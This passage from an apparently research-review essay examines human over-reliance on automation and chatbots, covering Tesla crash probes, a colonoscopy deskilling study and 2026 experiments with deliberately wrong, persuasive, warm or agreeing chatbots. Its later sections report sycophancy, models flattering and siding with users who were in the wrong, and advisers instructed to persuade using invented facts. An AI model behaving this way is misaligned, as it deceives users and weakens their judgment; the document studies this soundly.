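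Regulators are also examining Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns whether FSD fails to detect when visibility is too poor for the system and to warn the driver. CBT News reported that the agency closed the preliminary stage in March 2026 and began a fuller analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

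None of these investigations measures whether drivers watch the road less as they get used to automation. Measuring this would require recordings of the same drivers from their first trips onward, including the many trips on which nothing went wrong.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

In a Polish field study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used AI to find adenomas became worse at finding them without it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and doctors look for them with a camera during a colonoscopy. A doctor who misses one gets no immediate feedback, because any cancer may take years to appear.

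In late 2021, four centres introduced the AI, which marks suspicious areas on the screen. After that, whether doctors used it for a colonoscopy depended on the date. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

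| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for growths.

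But even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. In a trial that the researchers cite, the same device raised detection by about 20%. If it did so here, the 25.3% rate with AI implies a rate of about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% observed. The figures can therefore be explained without a loss of skill, but a loss is still possible, because less attentive doctors might also do worse with AI.

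The mix of patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients examined without AI, so the researchers could adjust for it only roughly. The extra work could also have led doctors to hurry, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look most carefully.

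The rate also fell unevenly, dropping from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. Among the 14 men, it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups that start with an unusually high rate often fall back towards the average. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study is weak evidence that AI caused doctors to lose skill, but it is a good reason to test for such a loss. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose an ability, so a change in effort or attention is more likely. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. A trial could randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI and test them on comparable patients after each.

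### What accident records leave out

Accident investigations can show how a cable, a software setting and a conversation on a ship's bridge all contributed to a failure, in detail that few experiments can match. But they leave out the uses that went well, as do records of saw injuries and court cases about lawyers who cited judgments invented by a chatbot.

Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a stopped car that their automation fails to detect. Of the 950 who are watching the road, 10 crash, and of the 50 who are not, 30 crash. The 5% of drivers who are not watching then account for 75% of the crashes. Figures like NHTSA's therefore suggest that looking away is dangerous, but they don't suggest that most Autopilot users look away.

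Studying cases because they ended in accidents can also inflate estimates of how much checking is worth. Comparing the Royal Majesty's two receivers every hour for three and a half years would have taken about 31,000 checks. If these had prevented one $7 million accident, each would have been worth about $228. But this ship is studied because it went aground. The autopilot's maker had about 200 such systems in service, and if only one ship in 200 had such an accident in that time, each check was worth about $1.14. That would still cover the cost of two minutes' work at $29 an hour, even without counting the danger to passengers.

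Clues can also look more obvious once people know how events turned out, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The chief officer's mistake about the buoy is easier to understand given that a target appeared at the right time, distance and bearing. Judging people by rules that existed beforehand can limit the bias. The cruise line already required officers to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark on time, so criticism of the second officer doesn't depend on hindsight.

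First accounts of an accident can be wrong about whether automation was responsible, and drivers and manufacturers may each want to avoid blame. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a resident in June 2026, the driver said he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). Investigators later found that he had fully pressed the accelerator, which suggested that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

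Blaming an accident on "over-trust" can make poor design seem like a weakness in the user. It also encourages telling people to pay attention, which only partly helped Skitka's students. A manufacturer can fix a specific fault, such as an alarm that lasts one second or a timer that resets after a glance. The NTSB identified such faults in both investigations, although it put "overreliance" first in its account of the Royal Majesty and in the title of its press release on the Ford crashes.

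### How far the laboratory results agree

The accidents support the laboratory finding that people miss failures when automation usually works. They also show that high stakes don't prevent omission errors or complacency, though they can't show whether people make these mistakes less often when lives are at risk. Experience gave limited protection in both settings. For example, the Royal Majesty's chief officer had been going to sea for 24 years.

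The laboratory explanation fits the ship less well. The NTSB cites the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as evidence that people monitor automation badly. But participants in that experiment caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and the ship's officers had fairly little else to do on a calm, clear voyage. Boredom over many hours may matter in ways short experiments don't capture. The warning's location probably mattered too, since the participants had the failing gauges in front of them, while the ship's GPS receiver was in another room.

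In Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member didn't significantly reduce errors. On the Royal Majesty, three officers and the master missed the fault, but they were all relying on the same source of information. The lookouts did notice the lights and the discoloured water, perhaps because their job was to watch the sea and not the map.

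## Experiments in which a chatbot gives wrong advice

Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only the answer's wording and reasoning to judge it by, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty could have looked up from the map at the sea. In three sets of experiments from 2026, researchers had a chatbot give wrong answers to some or all questions, then measured how often people went along with it.

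### How often people accept a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first of their three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone in a university laboratory. Another 238 could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on each puzzle. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. GPT-4o is now old, but its ability hardly matters here because the instructions fixed its answers.

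Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. On the discrimination scale from the first section, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, they scored 0.56.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, counting the puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Their average confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65% among people working alone. Participants who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

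Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. But the experiment doesn't show how much people thought before answering. Some would have made the same mistakes alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones. When the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted and followed it on about 42% of the puzzles (52.8% × 79.8%), yet their accuracy was only about 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. If wrong advice rarely led anyone to the right answer, about two thirds of the wrong answers they took from the chatbot replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway.

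Participants who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer of them, presumably because they could solve more of the puzzles themselves.

### Why a chatbot that is often wrong can still help

These participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but having the chatbot still raised their average score. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. In round figures, people with access to it get 71% right when it is right and 31% when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is:

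71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) = 31 + 40*p*

People working alone get 46% right. People using the chatbot do equally well when 31 + 40*p* = 46, where *p* is the share of the time the chatbot is right. This gives *p* = 0.375, so on average the chatbot helped if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. With unrounded figures, the break-even point is about 36%.

In the experiment the chatbot was right about half the time, so people averaged about 51% accuracy with access to it, five percentage points higher than without it, even though they followed four out of five of the wrong answers they saw. Their selectiveness added very little, since they would have scored about 50% by consulting the chatbot on every puzzle and accepting every answer.

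The calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever *p* is, which is unlikely far from the 50% that Shaw and Nave tested. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the formula predicts that users will be right 69% of the time. But people who found it so reliable would probably consult it more and question it less. Someone who accepted every answer would score 95%, but would get every puzzle wrong on which the chatbot was wrong, instead of solving 31% of them. Such a person would break even with a chatbot that was right 46% of the time, which is the accuracy people reach alone.

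An average also counts every error equally. That is fair for puzzles, but 20 correct answers about film trivia don't make up for one wrong answer about medication.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether a chatbot changes how often people decline to answer a question. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and all of them were free not to answer. Some could ask a chatbot running Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always answered these questions wrong.

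In the first experiment (Study 1a, with 314 people), participants said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without the chatbot and 6% with it. The chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored answers that were all wrong (Study 1b). These participants said "I don't know" to 44% of the questions without the chatbot and 3% with it.

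The other three studies also varied whether money was at stake. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The percentages in the table are shares of all the questions:

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no chatbot | "I don't know", chatbot | Correct, no chatbot | Correct, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
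| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Study 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people's average confidence without the chatbot was 29.6 out of 100, and they got 28% of the questions right. With the chatbot, their average confidence was 75.9, and they got 10% right. The results were similar when money was at stake. Average confidence was 37.7 without the chatbot and 73.5 with it, while people got 33% right without it and 17% with it. A confidence rating isn't quite the same as an estimated probability, but people's ratings were close to their accuracy when they didn't have the chatbot's answers.

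Even without the chatbot, people in Study 2 said "I don't know" less often than people in the other studies. The researchers suspected that asking about confidence encouraged guessing, so they dropped the question from Studies 3 and 4.

Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the effect to merely having access to AI advice. But in Study 2, participants with no money at stake asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions, so most of them were reacting to an actual answer. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the effect was about as large.

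The researchers also argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result, since the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, because participants had no way of knowing that someone had picked questions on which this model fails. Three better-known models they tried, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. A person who had found chatbots reliable on such topics had good reason to prefer an answer over "I don't know".

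The loss of right answers is harder to excuse. People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for the chatbot's wrong one. In most advice experiments, people instead give advice too little weight. They typically move only about a third of the way toward someone else's estimate, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

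### What money and time pressure change

Ten cents per question made people slightly more careful. With money at stake, participants asked for the chatbot's advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. In all three studies, those with the chatbot got 5 to 7 percentage points more of their answers right when money was at stake. Without the chatbot, money raised accuracy only in Study 2. (At one point Marcoccia and colleagues describe the result of Study 4 the other way round, but their figures are clear.)

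Money had a weaker effect on how often people answered "I don't know". It made no significant difference in Study 2, which mentioned the payment rule only at the start. In Study 3, a reminder appeared with every question, and the rate of "I don't know" answers rose by 9 percentage points without the chatbot and by 6 with it. Even then, people who had the chatbot answered about 76% of the questions wrongly, compared with 32% for people without it. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents with the chatbot and 3 cents without it.

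Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested money and feedback together on 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. The other group received neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
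|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers followed after consulting | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed after consulting | 80.0% | 57.7% |

With the bonus and feedback, participants followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so their discrimination improved from 0.54 to 0.67 on the scale used above. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The effects of the bonus and the feedback cannot be separated, because the same people received both.

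The chatbot's errors came at random, so feedback on one puzzle gave participants no simple way to tell whether its next answer was wrong. But they could learn that it was often wrong, which was a reason to work out the next puzzle themselves. They could also learn that the obvious answer to these puzzles tends to be wrong. Either lesson, or the money, would help explain why they did so much better on the puzzle without the chatbot.

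People who reason better need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it. To break even, the group without the bonus and feedback needed a chatbot that was right about 31% of the time, and the group with them needed one that was right about 53% of the time. A chatbot that was right half the time therefore gave the second group no average benefit, although they were much better at rejecting its errors. The 53% figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single puzzle per person. Considering that uncertainty alone, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

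It can even make sense to follow a tool that is less accurate than oneself, if thinking takes effort and little is at stake. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. Suppose a right answer gains *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and working the answer out takes effort worth *λ*. A person who cares only about the total should accept the AI's answer when:

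AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

With 10 cents to win or lose and effort worth 2 cents, the last term is 2/20, or 0.1, so it makes sense to follow an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than oneself. With $100 to win or lose, the term is almost zero, so people have more reason to be careful outside such experiments. But the rule applies only if people know how likely they and the AI each are to be right. Someone with more at stake has a reason to think harder, but may still not know that the chatbot is wrong about films.

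Holstein and colleagues had 180 people sort distorted pictures with the help of an AI, and tested two versions of a bonus for solving pictures independently. The bonus reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy when it applied only to pictures on which the AI's confidence was low. When it applied to every picture, it encouraged people to pursue the bonus even when doing so made them less accurate. Most people using a chatbot at home could not use this method, because they have neither someone to pay the bonus nor an AI with a useful measure of its own confidence.

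In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, time pressure mainly made people worse at the puzzles. A 30-second limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. It didn't lead people to consult the chatbot more, and there was no clear evidence that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Under the limit, people who chose to use the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

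### Calibration depends on learning the right answers

In the experiments so far, people met the chatbot's errors in a single short task, and most of them never learned which answers were wrong. Perhaps they would adjust if they could compare several of its answers with the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with four experiments, each of which worked in much the same way:

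1. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
3. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others didn't.
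4. They discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always argued against their first answer. The researchers recorded how often they switched.

The first two experiments used psychology students and the model GPT-4.5. Participants felt unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser answered it correctly for about half of them.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched, after learning the right answers (Experiment 1, 123 people) | Switched, without learning them (Experiment 2, 128 people) |
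|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. With feedback, people relied much less on the bad adviser, though 61% still followed its advice on the fifth question. That figure overstates the adviser's influence, because the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance on questions they were so unsure about.

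The two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with 420 students, randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. They also made the fifth question much harder for the adviser by using the one that each participant had answered correctly with the greatest confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong about it. Half of the students had conversations, while the others saw only a static hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

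| How often people switched to the wrong answer | Feedback, adviser had always been right | Feedback, adviser had always been wrong | No feedback, adviser had always been right | No feedback, adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

The feedback again made the difference. Without it, the apparent advantage of the bad adviser, 48% to 38%, could easily be due to chance.

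When the adviser made its first mistake, 67% of people gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of, even though they had calibrated their trust correctly. Feedback on earlier answers had shown them that the adviser's record was perfect, but it couldn't show them that this answer was wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty were in a similar position after three and a half years with a GPS receiver that worked.

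People who didn't receive feedback could still recognize some bad arguments. On the first four questions in the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched answers 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But catching some of its errors didn't make them rely on it less by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is bad.

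Students' opinions of the adviser also differed from their behaviour. In the second experiment, students who received no feedback thought the always-right adviser was wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed both equally. In the first, most students followed the always-wrong adviser, but students then rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. They were also unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

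Reliance began high and changed mainly when feedback revealed errors. In the second experiment, students followed the chatbot readily from the first conversation, and their reliance did not change systematically after that. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good adviser over time.

The design made calibration without feedback unusually hard. Participants had been right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two, with high confidence each time, so an always-right adviser and an always-wrong one each agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Nor could participants have tested the chatbot by asking about things they knew well, as people can partly do in ordinary life, because the questions were so misleading that 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

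The adviser also had instructions to persuade and was allowed to invent facts. Most mistakes by ordinary chatbots are unintended, and many chatbots back down when a user objects. In these experiments, the models openly abandoned a false position in only 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend one. The students received course credit but no reward for being right, and they had five short conversations in one session. The experiments can't show whether they would have grown warier over months of use or with their own money at risk.

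### Static hints and human advisers

Across all groups in the third experiment, conversations changed people's minds 42% of the time and static hints 17%. But a good record had a similar effect for both. People who got feedback switched more often for a source that had been right than for one that had been wrong, whether it gave reasons or only an answer. People don't seem to need a conversation to learn from a track record, although a conversation may help a source with a bad record keep persuading them.

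In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and people weren't told which. All 263 people who received advice got feedback. Over the five questions, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with the AI and 65% with a human. On the fifth question, when the adviser always disagreed with them, the results were:

| Adviser | Always right so far | Right half the time so far |
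|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

The small difference for human advisers could be due to chance. People apparently gave the AI much more credit for a good record than they gave another person.

One likely reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain why they were right, so a listener who learned that they were right may reasonably have thought they were lucky. The advisers were ordinary online participants, and they had to argue against their own answer on nearly half of the questions. Even when their position was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One argued that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

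A preference for machines is a less likely explanation. People who talked to a human did no better than chance at guessing whether they were talking to an AI, and those who thought they were were about as likely to switch as those who didn't. The experiment compared a well-informed program with strangers who had to defend a position they hadn't chosen, so it doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot to an expert, such as a pharmacist answering a question about tablets.

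It may also be easier to tell when a person is defending a falsehood than when an AI is. On the fifth question, human advisers won people over 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%. The AI's gap looks smaller, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant. Across all four experiments, people resisted false claims better than true ones only when they already felt sure of their answer. People who were 50% confident were about as easy to persuade of a false claim as of a true one, and people tend to ask chatbots about questions they are unsure of.

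### Why ordinary questions rarely bring feedback

The students with feedback learned the right answer within seconds, from a source they had no reason to doubt, and the answer showed clearly whether the adviser had been right. A drill gives similar evidence when it stalls in the wall, but a chatbot's user rarely gets it. Jones and colleagues list several reasons:

- People mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they are poorly placed to spot an error.
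- The result may come long afterwards. Advice on savings, diet or a career can take years to prove right or wrong.
- The result may have many causes. Someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's changes to her application hurt her chances, made no difference or nearly got her an interview.
- There may be no result at all. Nobody ever settles some questions about history, politics or why a friend stopped calling.

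Users get quick feedback on some of a chatbot's answers. A spreadsheet formula may return an error, and a recipe may produce a flat cake. But this feedback reveals only some mistakes, since a formula can run without an error and still add up the wrong column. A user who learns from such cases that a chatbot is good with spreadsheets may also trust it on medical questions, where she would never have seen it fail.

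Researchers have seldom tested feedback directly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies in which people worked with an AI. Only 10 of the studies gave participants feedback on how their decisions had turned out, and none compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session without practice or feedback. Such studies can show how people treat an unfamiliar tool, but they give people little chance to learn when to trust it.

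Berger and colleagues compared how well a person and an AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. On average, the pair did 0.12 standard deviations better in studies with feedback and 0.17 worse in studies without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, pairs did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. An explanation may help mainly when people can find out whether it led them to the right answer, but the studies differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't prove that. The randomised comparison by Jones and colleagues is stronger evidence that feedback itself changes reliance.

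Feedback would also work more slowly with a good chatbot because its errors are rare, whereas the students learned of four errors in a few minutes.

A user can get some feedback herself by checking answers that look right as well as those that look doubtful. If she checks 20 answers picked at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

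## Experiments on whether conversation itself raises trust

Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an adviser changed people's minds more often than static hints did. But the conversations also contained more words, reasons and chances to persuade, any of which could explain the difference. To find out what conversation adds, researchers have to change one feature at a time, such as the length or friendliness of a reply.

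These experiments also need to show people both right and wrong answers, to see whether the feature raises trust in general or makes errors harder to spot.

### From ELIZA to chatbots

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in what users typed and turned their statements into questions. Some users thought it understood them. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" when people see more understanding or empathy in a program than its workings justify (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*).

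In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers aren't people. For example, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) cites research showing that compliments from a computer can please people about as much as compliments from a person. Researchers have since questioned how well Nass's findings replicate. The computers he studied could barely hold a conversation, so experiments with chatbots are a better guide to how people respond now.

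### Conversational manner and format

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. Participants found the false information more credible in the conversational style. One of the false claims, reported in a university news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

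Liao and Sundar think that a conversational style works by suppressing the common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. In a conference abstract on the same experiment, they had given a different reason, that the style makes people feel they are dealing with a social being. Both explanations could be true. The researchers varied the style but not these beliefs, so the experiment is stronger evidence that style matters than it is for either explanation.

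The experiment also tested a tool for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no tool. The icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it, McVerry reports.

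People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, but this objection doesn't apply to the required button, which everyone in that group had to click to continue. The buttons probably worked better than the icon because they gave people information about the particular answer, much as outcome feedback does, while the icon only warned that errors were possible. Because every answer in the experiment was wrong, it can't show whether a conversational style also makes people believe right answers more, or whether people who checked a right answer would keep trusting it.

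Two other experiments included accurate information and kept the content the same across formats. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave 1,222 people short texts on general knowledge, half of which contained factual errors or internal contradictions. Some read each text on a static encyclopedia page, others watched a video in which a chatbot seemed to type it out, and others heard a voice assistant read it.

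In both of the study's experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read them on the static page. They did significantly worse with the typed chat than with the static page only in the second experiment. It made no difference whether the sources were named ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia or had no brand.

In both experiments, the typed chat gave people a stronger sense of interacting with an intelligent being than the static page did (3.72 versus 2.49 out of 7 in the first experiment, and 3.53 versus 2.56 in the second). If that feeling were the main reason people miss errors, the typed chat should have made errors clearly harder to spot both times. But participants only watched, and the feeling might matter more when people ask their own questions.

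Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, compared three formats with 405 people in Poland. Each participant saw two true and two false health claims, as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. They rated how credible each text was from 1 to 5:

| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
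|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no significant difference to how people rated true claims. But people rated false claims as more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, which roughly halved the gap between their ratings of true and false claims. This is better evidence than Liao and Sundar's result that people are poor at telling true claims from false ones. Even so, the average rating for false claims was below the midpoint of 3 in every format, so people tended to doubt them.

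The forum post made false claims seem more credible than the chatbot did, so whatever caused the effect isn't unique to AI. The formats also differed in more than conversation. The forum page showed votes and a username that suggested health expertise, while the article had a photograph and share buttons. The experiment used only two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and the other saying that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication, and other claims might produce a different pattern.

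### Length and confident wording

Chatbots often give a long explanation where a short answer would do. In the study described in the first section, Steyvers and colleagues tested whether length makes people more confident that an answer is right. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read ordinary explanations from three models. Another 179 read explanations that varied in length and wording. The longest explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons.

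People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. On the discrimination scale used earlier, where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones. Most people knew too little about the subjects to check the explanations, so the extra words mainly reassured them.

Wording also had a strong effect. People were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure", less confident in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in answers worded as unsure. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to how likely the model was to be right. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate, so matching the two deliberately might reduce misplaced trust.

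People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations conveyed very little of the information in those confidence levels, which could have helped users.

The study probably exaggerates how much people overestimate chatbots in general. The researchers deliberately picked questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on everyday questions would guess too high. But this doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a mix of easy and hard questions should make that easier.

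Following the models was still fairly sensible. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

A chatbot's confident wording may also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

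### Warmth

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested warmth alone by rewriting a chatbot's answers in a friendlier style. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Each of the 199 participants saw six answers, three right and three wrong. They could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools before choosing from four options.

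When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement, so a person who would otherwise have agreed with half of the wrong answers would have agreed with about 67% of them, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because it suggests over-reliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, enough to raise agreement from 50% to about 66%, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of warmth on agreement across all six answers was also not statistically significant. The results suggest that warmth may make people somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, but they don't show that it makes errors harder to recognise.

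Warmth didn't significantly lower people's accuracy either, even on questions where the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the other two wrong options. Warmth also didn't significantly change how often people questioned the chatbot or looked elsewhere.

The experiment may understate the effect of warmth. Participants already rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, and the warm one 5.66, a modest difference. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who had agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes. That is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but it could also exclude the users who rely on chatbots most carelessly.

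### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It differs from warmth, because a warm chatbot can still tell someone she is wrong. Sycophancy removes disagreement, one of the few signs of a mistake that a conversation can provide. If a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and leaves out half of what happened, a friend might ask about the other half, while a sycophantic chatbot takes her side.

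*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a forum's verdict isn't always right, but the models clearly judged people more gently than the forum did.

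In the most realistic of Cheng and colleagues' three experiments with people, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

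They also trusted the agreeing chatbot more, rating its capability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, but Cheng and colleagues didn't track whether they actually did.

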